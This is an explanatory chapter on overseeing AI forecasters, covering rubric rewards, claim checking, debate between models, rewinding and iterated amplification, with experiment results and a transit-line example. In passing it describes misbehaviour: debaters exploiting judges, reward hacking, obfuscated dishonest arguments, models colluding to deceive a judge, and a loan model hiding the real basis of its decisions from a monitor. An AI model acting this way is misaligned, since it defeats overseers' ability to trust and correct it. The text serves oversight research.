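A developer can also reward a forecaster using a rubric, a fixed list of criteria for good reasoning. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model this way, without using any outcomes. The model researches a question in stages. After each stage, it records its current probability, the evidence so far and what it still needs to investigate, then discards the raw search results.

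A second model grades each stage on its searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes. Each area has three criteria, each worth up to 2 points. The reward is the total divided by the maximum of 30, so a stage with 22 points earns 0.73. Inventing a fact or distorting the notes makes the reward −1, regardless of the other marks.

To test the value of grading by stage, Chai and colleagues also trained models that received one grade for the whole attempt. They used two algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO. The table gives Brier scores on 229 ForecastBench questions.

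| | Before rubric training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade for the whole attempt | 0.198 | 0.197 | 0.179 |
| A grade for each stage | 0.192 | 0.151 | 0.176 |

Grading by stage made a large difference with PPO and almost none with GRPO. The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the models graded by stage had first trained on examples of the note-taking method. On 126 Polymarket questions, the best model scored 0.147, which was better than several much larger models but worse than the market price, at 0.134. This is good evidence that a rubric can improve forecasts without any outcomes, at least over short horizons.

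Chai and colleagues also prove that grading each stage makes training less noisy than waiting for the outcome, without changing its average direction. The proof assumes that each grade equals the average reward that eventually follows from that stage. To give such grades for the transit line, a judge would already need to know the best available forecast.

Han and colleagues, who train on next-day outcomes, object that rubrics leave a gap between what training rewards and what a forecaster is meant to do. A finding that Chai and colleagues use to justify their rubric may support this objection. They looked for errors, such as overstated evidence, in 150 research attempts on 30 questions. Attempts with errors predicted the outcome about as often as attempts without them. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes do not reveal bad reasoning, but the same result would appear if the errors on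 their list had little effect on accuracy. Thirty questions are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues ran a much larger test on human forecasts in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026). They studied 55,463 forecasts with written explanations from a tournament held between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o scored each explanation for 60 patterns, such as using statistics on past events or oversimplifying, and the team fitted weights to combine the scores into a single grade. The grade's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters over a season. The second figure is higher because averaging over many questions removes much of the luck. With the same weights, the correlations in a later study were 0.16 and 0.46.

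The grade was better at identifying weak forecasts than at finding the best ones. The lowest-graded ninth of forecasts had Brier scores that averaged 0.13 worse than the median of other recent forecasts on the same question. The third-lowest ninth were only 0.04 worse, and above that point Brier scores differed little as grades rose. A developer could therefore use such a rubric to reject poor reports more confidently than to choose among good ones. Relying on the rubric in training is harder, because training keeps pushing the model towards the top of the scale, where the grade is least informative.

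The grade also did better than most human ratings. On tournament forecasts that people had rated, the grade had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy, and the ratings had 0.07. People rated longer explanations higher, although length was unrelated to accuracy. In the later study, human ratings did about as well as the grade on single forecasts but were worse at identifying good forecasters.

Consistency between an explanation and its forecast had the largest positive weight in the grade. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they had a model grade the reasoning of AI forecasters. GPT-5's main advantages over Gemini 2.5 Flash were in combining evidence and stating a probability that fitted its argument. The two models were equally good at extracting evidence from their sources.

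### Checking a report claim by claim

Many errors in a long report are plain mistakes that a checker can trace to a source. In *VERIHARNESS*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt the same task ten times, then use fresh copies of that model to check claims against the task's files. One copy investigates claims the attempts disagree on, and another looks for errors in the claims they share. A third copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and lists the corrections it needs.

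In one example, two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and another gives it as 120 million dollars. The files show that the higher figure comes from the final accounts and the lower one from a draft. They also show that the revenue is in euros, so every attempt had the wrong currency.

The method raised the average score on five benchmarks of office work from 47.2 to 53.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 49.6 to 56.1 with Claude Opus 4.8. A simpler checker with the same files and tools, but without the separate investigations or list of common mistakes, raised the averages to 50.7 and 53.1. Majority voting raised them to only 47.5 and 50.4.

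Voting does poorly partly because the attempts share errors. On one benchmark, 34% of the values that all ten Opus attempts agreed on were wrong. The copy that examined shared claims never rejected a correct one, but it missed many errors. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

For the transit report, a checker could confirm that past projects fell short by the stated percentages, that the arithmetic is right and that the population forecast comes from the city's plan. These checks would remove real errors, but ridership in the tenth year is not yet known, so the checker could not settle which past projects make the best comparison or how much the future will differ from them.

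### When good reasoning is a poor guide

Judges may prefer conventional reasoning to correct reasoning. In 2003, a forecaster who allowed for an unnamed new rival to the bus would have had little evidence to cite, and a judge might have marked her down for speculating. However, the tournament data suggest that experts know fairly well what good reasoning looks like. Of the 36 patterns clearly related to forecasters' accuracy, 34 had the effect Karvetski and colleagues had predicted. One exception was a pattern they called "wallowing in uncertainty". They expected it to go with poor forecasts, but it went with slightly better ones, so a rubric based only on their expectations would have penalised it.

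The answer may also not have come from the written reasoning. In the loan task, the monitor read everything the model wrote, and each sentence of the summary looked like an ordinary remark about income or employment. The researchers confirmed the real basis of the decisions by changing only the applicant's nationality. The council could run a similar test by asking for the forecast twice, once after telling the model that most members support the line and once after telling it that most oppose it. If the probability changes but the stated reasons do not mention the council's views, the reasons do not fully explain the answer. This test detects only influences that someone thinks to vary.

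A report can also reach a wrong answer through sound steps if it starts from a bad premise. Suppose the city's plan overstates future population by 20%, and ridership in the demand model rises in proportion to population. The forecast will be 20% too high, even if the AI quotes the plan accurately and calculates correctly. A judge who grades each step may also trust the plan and miss the error.

### Using outcomes to correct the rubric

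A rubric gives a reward within minutes, and if the judge never looks at results, the model has no incentive to tamper with them. But any mistake in the rubric stays in the training until someone checks the rubric against outcomes. Lee and colleagues propose rewarding forecasters for both reasoning and outcomes, using a judge trained on experts' comparisons of pairs of arguments. For long horizons, a developer could instead use the few outcomes that arrive to revise the rubric, just as she could to correct provisional grades.

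UniPat AI (2026) describes an automated version in a press release for its forecasting system, Echo. A search scores models' reasoning against many possible criteria and favours the criteria whose scores best match a ranking based on real outcomes. According to Machine Heart's *Echo*, language models write the candidate rubrics, and the search runs separately for each subject. The politics rubric has 20 criteria, including whether a forecaster notices that an expected event has not happened and whether the forecaster separates officials' statements from their actions.

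A search through many candidate rubrics can find a good match by luck, even if the criteria sound sensible, as these do. If the search ranked only the 12 models on UniPat AI's leaderboard, about one worthless rubric in a thousand would still reach a rank correlation of 0.8. The company's model leads that leaderboard, but its narrow lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro (a rating of 1034.2 to 1032.2) is weak evidence that the method works.

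Zhang and colleagues tested their revised criteria on new tasks. They gave their checker the graders' comments on its failures and let it write its own list of mistakes to look for. Starting with no list, it improved by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another, and did better than with a list written by people. In separate runs on the two benchmarks, the checker added a warning to its list that repeating a calculation and getting the same number does not prove the calculation right.

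Correcting the rubric often would bring back some of the problems of outcome-based training. If a developer adds a criterion whenever someone discovers a bad result, she rewards models whose bad results stay hidden, as in Christiano's example of the business. A criterion chosen by automated search may also work for reasons nobody understands, so the judge could no longer tell why she approves a step. It seems safer to revise the rubric rarely, and only when someone can explain why the old criterion failed.

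The city could begin now, without waiting ten years, by collecting consultants' reports on lines that opened long ago, having a model grade their reasoning, and testing which criteria went with accurate forecasts. If a criterion's correlation with accuracy were 0.19, like that of the grade for single forecasts in the tournament, the city would need about 215 reports for a four-in-five chance of detecting it, but the database of large American transit projects contains only 164 projects.

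## Debate between models before a judge

A judge who grades a ridership report alone may trust the city's plan and miss an inflated population figure in it. Debate rewards a second model for finding that error and showing it to her. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

### How a debate works

A debate has five steps:

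1. A judge puts a question to two models, usually copies of the same one.
2. Each model gives an answer. In many experiments, the researchers instead assign the right answer to one model and a wrong answer to the other.
3. The models make short statements to the judge, and each can read the earlier ones.
4. After a fixed number of turns, the judge decides which model gave her more true and useful information.
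5. The winner earns a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and training makes winning arguments more common.

Because one model's gain is the other's loss, neither benefits from letting its opponent's errors stand.

The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar must keep a false story consistent with everything the judge could check, while an honest opponent needs to find only one place where the story fails. Irving and his co-authors supported this hypothesis with a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. But the debaters could mislead the judge only by choosing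 which pixels to show, not by lying about them, whereas a model can easily invent a statistic.

### A debate about the transit line

Suppose one model gives the line a 0.8 chance of carrying 40,000 riders a day in its tenth year, another gives it 0.5, and a council member judges their debate.

The 0.5 model first cites the record of similar lines, which would cut the consultants' forecast of 60,000 riders by a third, to 40,000. The 0.8 model replies that lines with forecasts made since 2000 carried only about 22% fewer riders than predicted, which would reduce the forecast to about 47,000. The council member cannot tell which comparison is better.

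The 0.5 model then accepts the 22% figure for the sake of argument and questions the 60,000. It states that 9,000 of those riders would come from an office district that has no planning permission. If the 0.8 model denies this, the dispute comes down to whether a permit exists, and the council member can look that up in the city's register the same afternoon. If she finds no permit, the forecast becomes

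(60,000 − 9,000) × 0.78 ≈ 39,800 riders.

The line then has roughly a 50% chance of reaching 40,000, even by the 0.8 model's preferred comparison. The council member has settled the debate without understanding the consultants' demand model. This would have been harder if the debating models had disagreed about how many people will work from home in the 2040s, because no register records that.

Both models have only today's evidence, so even a perfect debate can give the judge no more than the best available forecast of the outcome.

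Training on debates pulls the models' answers towards the judge's final estimate. Suppose she picks the model whose probability is closer to that estimate. If she ends at 0.5, a model that answers 0.5 can't lose, so both models learn to answer 0.5. If the arguments leave her at 0.7 because she is too optimistic about transit, both learn to answer 0.7. Debate therefore improves the training signal only if it brings the judge closer to the best available forecast than she would get alone.

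### What the complexity result promises

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to show how much a debate could achieve in principle. They modelled the judge as a computer limited to a polynomial amount of work, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

When one model submits a written proof to such a judge, she can check answers to problems in the class NP. For example, she can easily check a completed sudoku, even if it was hard to fill in. If two models debate and both play perfectly, she can judge every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

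A board game illustrates where debate's extra power comes from. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a game that lasts 30 moves, with ten options at each. There are 10³⁰ possible games, far too many to examine. In a debate, the model that answers yes plays first and the model that answers no plays second. If both play perfectly, the winner's answer is correct. The judge only needs to know the rules and follow 30 moves. Similarly, each turn in a good debate narrows the dispute to the part of the argument that the other side considers weakest.

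The result assumes that the models play perfectly, which could take more computation than any real model has, and that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) adds that debate also assumes one of the two models will argue for the truth. If neither model points out an error, the judge never hears about it.

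The result still holds when some steps of the reasoning require a human judgement or a database lookup that nobody can reduce to rules. But the proof assumes those judgements are correct, so if people systematically misjudge which cities are comparable, even a flawless debate will reproduce their mistake.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Beth Barnes tested debate on people at OpenAI, and she and Christiano described the results in 2020. The debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled that Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules before finding one she could not fix. A debater could win with a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained an error neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that something seemed off, and the other could reply that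 a real error would be easy to point out.

Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the 0.8 model supports its forecast with an argument of 100 steps that each look 99% likely to be right. One step is wrong, but the 0.5 model can't tell which. If it picks a step at random for the council member to examine, it has a 1% chance of finding the error. The other 99% of the time, she examines a sound step and sees that the 0.5 model's objection to it was wrong.

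The honest model may have to do far more work than the dishonest one, which undermines the claim that lies are easy to refute. Irving thinks this problem could affect any method in which models help people supervise stronger models, including amplification, and said nobody has a good solution.

Two later protocols try to reduce the honest model's work. In doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, the models write out their reasoning as a long computation. One model disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest model needs only a polynomial amount of computation to win, even if its opponent can use exponentially more. For example, if the consultants' demand model is a spreadsheet with 100,000 cells, an honest model can recompute it, find the first cell where its result differs from its opponent's, and ask the judge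 to check that cell.

This works when the answer comes from a procedure that both models can run. In an obfuscated argument, the dishonest model can make 100 plausible claims without deriving them from any such procedure, so the honest model has nothing to rerun.

The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each and does not have to say which is false. The prover can then object that a particular probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim.

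In a simplified version of the 100-step argument, the estimator gives every step a probability of 0.99. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The argument therefore does not establish its conclusion, even though nobody has found the wrong step. The prover gains little by disputing any single estimate, because 0.99 is close to the best estimate anyone can make for each step.

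An honest argument with the same structure would fail in the same way, because an estimator that could not quite confirm its 100 steps would still arrive at 37% even if all of them were right. The protocol's guarantee therefore needs a stability condition. The true answer must have at least one supporting argument whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its parts are slightly wrong. Unlike a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, an average over twelve comparable transit lines meets this condition, because an error of one percentage point in each figure moves the average by at most one point.

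Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Forecasts that rest on many separate comparisons seem more promising than long deductions about how a future AI system will behave. But if all the comparisons depend on one source, an error in that source could shift them all.

### Checking a model without trusting an opponent

Guan and colleagues remove the need for an honest debater by using an advantage that developers have over AI models. A developer can save a snapshot of a model's state and restore it after each question, so the model has no memory of the other questions and cannot tailor its answers to them. A detective does something similar by questioning two suspects in separate rooms, so that neither can adjust a story to fit the other's.

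First, the model works through the whole problem, including its claimed answer to every small judgement. The judge then asks about a few of these judgements at random, rewinding the model each time, and checks the answers against a human judgement or a database. Cryptographic methods can also force a model to commit to its answers in advance, but Guan and colleagues' protocol avoids their overhead and unproven assumptions.

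The method applies only to robust computations, in which the final answer would stay the same if a small share of the judgements changed. Suppose a forecast combines 10,000 small judgements and would survive errors in up to 5% of them. If the forecast doesn't follow from the true judgements, more than 500 of the model's claims must be false. A person who checks 60 at random would miss all of them with a probability of less than

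0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%.

In a test inspired by the 2018 digit experiment, the largest computation would have needed about 67 million calls to the digit-recognising program. Rewinding let the checker verify the results with a median of about 76 calls. It saved time only on computations that needed more than about seven million calls, and on the largest it took an eighth as long as doing the work directly.

The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes in storage that the developer does not rewind. Robustness is also hard to achieve in policy advice. If the city's forecast depends heavily on one estimate of its future population, changing that judgement would change the answer, and a random check of 60 judgements would probably miss the change.

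*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) also does without the second model. A person asks one model to support a claim and chooses details to check. Each passed check adds evidence, and she accepts the claim once the total crosses a threshold she set in advance. She rejects it if any check fails or if she runs out of rounds. If she knows how likely each check is to expose a false claim and how often she makes mistakes herself, she can limit the chance of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the model replies.

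The main example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 50 requirements and violates one, a random check has a one in 50 chance of finding the violation. The organiser would need 149 random checks to reduce her chance of approving the schedule to below 5%, so she would do better to check all 50 requirements once. If bad schedules always violated at least a tenth of the requirements, 29 random checks would be enough.

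More checks also create more chances to reject a good schedule. If the organiser wrongly marks a requirement as failed 1% of the time, a perfect schedule has a 75% chance of passing 29 checks but only a 22% chance of passing 149. Zhang and colleagues show that many small checks can still work better than one large one when the small checks are much easier for a tired or inexpert person to do correctly.

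They ran simulations on graduate-level science questions and Humanity's Last Exam, with a second language model in the person's place. Answers that the second model accepted without asking for changes were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The theory is also hard to apply to the transit forecast as a whole, because if the claim that the line will carry 40,000 riders is false, no check available today has a known chance of exposing it. The council could use the protocol to verify the figures the forecast relies on.

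### Experiments with human judges

The main experiments of 2023 and 2024 gave mixed results. They usually compared debate with consultancy, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes as a model arguing for a randomly assigned answer without an opponent. Michael and colleagues, and then Khan and colleagues, found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. When Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges that had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer on their own. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters quoting a text that the judge could not see.

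Recent experiments have tested judges without hiding the evidence from them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 decisions by people and over 75,000 by language models. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose between the statements before reading the debate and again afterward. About half started with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one.

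| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's accuracy improved significantly after a debate but not after a consultancy. This is encouraging, but the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above guessing, and a developer who trained on those verdicts would reward the liar in more than four debates in ten.

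The developer could get a cleaner training signal by combining several judges' verdicts or keeping only those the judges felt sure of. Weighting votes by confidence gave the best human result in the table. Individual judges in the debate and discussion groups were right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate, but 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident, and they may have come disproportionately from easier questions. Letting the judges discuss the debate before deciding did not improve their accuracy.

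Debate also seemed to help people with questions that the models had not discussed. After reading a debate about one part of a subject, 58.4% of judges were right about a different part, compared with 50.6% who were right about the original part before the debate. This result was not statistically significant.

### Experiments with AI judges

A developer would probably use AI judges for most of a model's training, because people are too slow and expensive to read every debate. Carro and colleagues found that AI judges benefited less reliably than people. Of the five commercial models they tested without assigning beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse in debate, though that decline could have been chance. Gemma, a small open model, had a large and significant decline.

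They also told some AI judges to hold a false belief about the subject. In this condition, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are weak evidence about ordinary bias, because a model that keeps defending a belief from its instructions may just be following them. A similar bias from training would be more worrying, because the instructions would not reveal it.

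In another test, panels of AI judges discussed the debate. When every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, though the difference was clear only with seven judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that the first finding could be evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That finding is indirect evidence at most, because judges instructed to hold a false belief may simply have stuck to it more firmly, and none earned a reward for exposing an error.

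*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies conditions under which an AI judge benefits from debate. In this version of debate, one model proposes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree. Neither has to defend an answer it believes to be wrong. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than making a consultant argue for a randomly assigned answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with solutions that a program could verify.

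They measured judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
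| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains were statistically significant, although a simpler prompt reduced the first to 7.3 points. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test a pair for both conditions before relying on debate.

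In the three successful pairs, debate reduced judges' approval of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. This is useful for training, where rewarding a wrong solution does more harm than failing to reward a right one.

A critic can also mislead the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same project, reports judges' recall, which is the share of relevant cases they identified correctly. With the two larger Qwen models, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop may be due to harder questions, since a problem that confuses the critic will often confuse the judge too.

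Removing the later turns made no measurable difference to the judges' accuracy. A single criticism produced most of the improvement. This is convenient for developers but leaves the theory largely untested, because the PSPACE result depends on a long exchange that gradually narrows the dispute, and the models in these experiments did not gain from one. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models can debate for only a couple of turns before their accuracy breaks down, whereas people can debate for hours.

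### Training with debate, and tests still to be run

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution, and the first replies before a judge decides. According to Carro and colleagues, this work provided the first evidence that training on debates leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. They also cite a study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

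The questions in Carro's and Elasky's experiments had known answers, and none was a forecast. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their results extend to tasks without a programmatic check. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) studied the related problem of reviewing AI safety research and found that debate had little or no benefit over a lone judge.

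A developer could test debate on forecasts by using questions whose outcomes the models and the judge don't know. Suppose two models give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the best available forecast is 0.5. Choosing the second model improves the Brier score by 0.09 on average, but the difference varies by about 0.3 from one question to the next. The developer would therefore need about 45 such independent questions to distinguish a judge who chooses well from one who is lucky. Replayable strategy games such as Freeciv would give a clearer answer with fewer questions.

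### Whether debate can supervise much stronger systems

Experiments with today's models can't show directly whether debate would work with models far more capable than their judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tried to extrapolate by pitting models of different strengths against each other in four games, including debate. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable deceivers gained hardly any advantage. Elasky and colleagues note that debate had the highest success rate of the four games for the same gap in ability, but that success declined in every game as the supervised system became stronger. The debate game also assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other.

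*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to establish before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. This one requires that the model has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest after deployment, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The last condition is easier to meet for routine research than for deciding whether to switch on a system that could do irreversible harm. Honesty would not settle that decision either, because an honest model may be wrong about how a future system will behave.

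One of the main objections to debate is that the two models might cooperate. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that playing AI systems against each other would stop working once they could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. Two copies of one model might find it especially easy to coordinate. The rewards in a debate discourage cooperation, because a model that stays silent about its opponent's error loses the round. But those rewards only work reliably if the models care more about winning debates than about anything they could gain by deceiving the judge together.

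Yudkowsky and Irving discussed their disagreements for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records that they began by taking turns to state beliefs, while the listener raised a hand higher to show stronger disagreement. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligent systems was probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed what Irving's new organisation could achieve, and after that whether people could supervise much stronger systems with methods such as debate.

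However, Irving is not confident that present methods will work. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove that any supervision method developers use would work reliably at superhuman levels, even in a simplified mathematical setting. He expects a fairly abrupt change when models pass human ability, because all the evidence developers have comes from below that point. He gives the example of a Go program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength and soon learns moves that beat that opponent but would lose badly to a strong player. Similarly, a debater that trains for long enough against a fixed judge could learn whatever persuades that judge. He thinks AI development should already have slowed to leave more time for such problems.

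The two men therefore agree that current methods are inadequate but disagree about whether research could fix them in time. Obfuscated arguments are a useful test of this disagreement. If particular protocols cause them, better rules might remove them, and prover-estimator debate is an attempt at such rules. If most important questions about powerful AI have no stable arguments that a person could follow, no rules would give the honest side a reliable advantage.

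Irving is chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. They hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million. They write in their founding statement that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to give developers confidence in a superintelligent system before they train it. Resolution aims to provide that confidence through several parallel lines of research, any of which could fail.

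One aim is an asymptotic guarantee for methods such as debate, meaning a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training time and data increase. Resolution hopes to prove this under explicit assumptions about training, though it doesn't expect to prove it for real neural networks. It then hopes to change how developers train models so that the assumptions come closer to being true. It also wants to know whether training can reach the honest strategy, because a proof that honesty is the best strategy in a debate is of little use if training settles on a different one.

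Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of this research, and favours theory partly because a proof can be checked when it is written. This avoids some of the delay in verifying AI safety research, but only for the mathematics. The founders acknowledge that their proofs will describe simplified models and will also need experimental tests. They are not confident that automated research will succeed in time, because choosing which theorems are worth proving takes judgement, and mistakes in it can be very hard to catch.

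## Building a judgement out of smaller questions

In the debate about the transit line, the two models followed one disputed path, from the ridership forecast down to a missing planning permission. Amplification splits a question among many helpers and also explores the other branches. Christiano and colleagues proposed training a model on the helpers' combined answers, so that it could learn to handle questions that nobody can answer or judge alone.

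### The training cycle

Iterated amplification has five steps:

1. A person reads a question and writes several subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person uses their answers to write an answer to the original question.
4. Training makes the model more likely to give that final answer directly, without splitting the question.
5. The cycle starts again, with the newly trained model as the helper.

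The fourth step is distillation, which replaces a slow procedure involving many copies with a single model that answers at once.

At first the helpers' answers are useless, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones the model has learned to answer, and the model learns to answer the harder ones too. Recursive reward modelling follows a similar cycle, except that the helpers help a person rate answers.

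No one has time to split every training question by hand, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. That model then does most of the splitting and combining. The person has to keep supplying new examples, because she will respond differently as the helpers' answers improve.

The helpers don't have to work together efficiently. If a person with ten copies of the model does 10% better than one copy alone, eight cycles could more than double performance (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). But that assumes distillation loses nothing. If each new model did 10% worse than the procedure it imitates, performance would fall by 1% each cycle (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

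### A person consulting copies of herself

Paul Christiano describes the ideal behind this training in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers each of her questions exactly as she would if she had the same machine. In effect, she consults copies of herself, who can consult further copies.

Suppose the first model perfectly imitates a transit planner working alone. A planner with five copies of it is equivalent to a team of six planners. If distillation is also perfect, the next cycle is equivalent to 31 planners, the one after that to 156, and the tenth to about 12 million. The trained model learns to give the answer that this tree of planners would have given, without running the tree each time it answers a question.

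Twelve million copies of one planner have far more time than she does, but they share her blind spots, so if she is too optimistic about transit, they are too. A commenter on Christiano's post raised the stranger problem that more than one machine can fit the definition. If an answer were so persuasive that anyone who read it repeated it, a machine that gave this answer to every question would be imitating its user correctly. Training that starts with questions the person can answer alone should make such a loop less likely, although a persuasive error could still spread up the tree.

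### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the training cycle on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network. In another, the model received a fixed rule for rearranging 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after applying the rule many times. A question about 32 rearrangements splits into two about 16, and these split again until only single rearrangements remain, which a program can look up.

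Amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used no correct answers and only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the two conditions the method needs: people must be able to identify the smaller parts of a task and do the smallest parts themselves. Christiano and colleagues assumed both in their experiments, in which a program split the tasks and no people took part. They acknowledge that their results do not show whether people can split real-world questions.

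### The transit question as a tree

To show what a realistic split might look like, Christiano and colleagues sketched a tree for comparing two transit systems. A tree for the council's question might have these leaves, meaning questions that nobody splits further:

| Leaf | Can anyone check the answer this year? |
|---|---|
| How far did ridership on similar lines fall short of forecasts? | Yes, in published records |
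| How many people live near the planned stations? | Yes, in the census |
| How many passengers can the trains carry at rush hour? | Yes, from the timetable and train design |
| Does the planned office district have permission? | Yes, in the city's register |
| Which past lines make the best comparison? | No, experts may disagree |
| How many days a week will people work from home in the 2040s? | No |
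| Will a new rival to public transport appear? | No |

The tree separates facts from judgements, so the council can see which parts of the forecast someone has checked. But it doesn't make the judgements easier, and one of them may decide the answer. Suppose the other leaves give a forecast of 45,000 riders, and 60% of those trips are by commuters travelling five days a week. If those commuters worked from home one more day a week, ridership would fall by 0.6 × 20% = 12%, to 39,600, and the answer would change from yes to no.

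Christiano and colleagues' tree also includes questions of value, such as how to weigh immediate drawbacks against long-term ones. They hope the model will learn people's values from how people combine answers.

### How errors grow

Suppose the planner splits the council's question into five parts, and helpers split each part into five and then into five again, which gives 125 leaves. If the final answer depends on every leaf, and each leaf is right 99% of the time, the chance that they are all right is only

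0.99¹²⁵ ≈ 28%.

Now suppose three helpers answer each leaf independently and the majority decides. A leaf goes wrong only if at least two of them make an error, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance that the whole tree is right rises to

0.9997¹²⁵ ≈ 96%.

This gain shrinks if the helpers make the same mistakes. The chance is about 53% if all three share half their errors, and it returns to 28% if they share all of them. Copies of one model are likely to share many errors, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' tests of office work.

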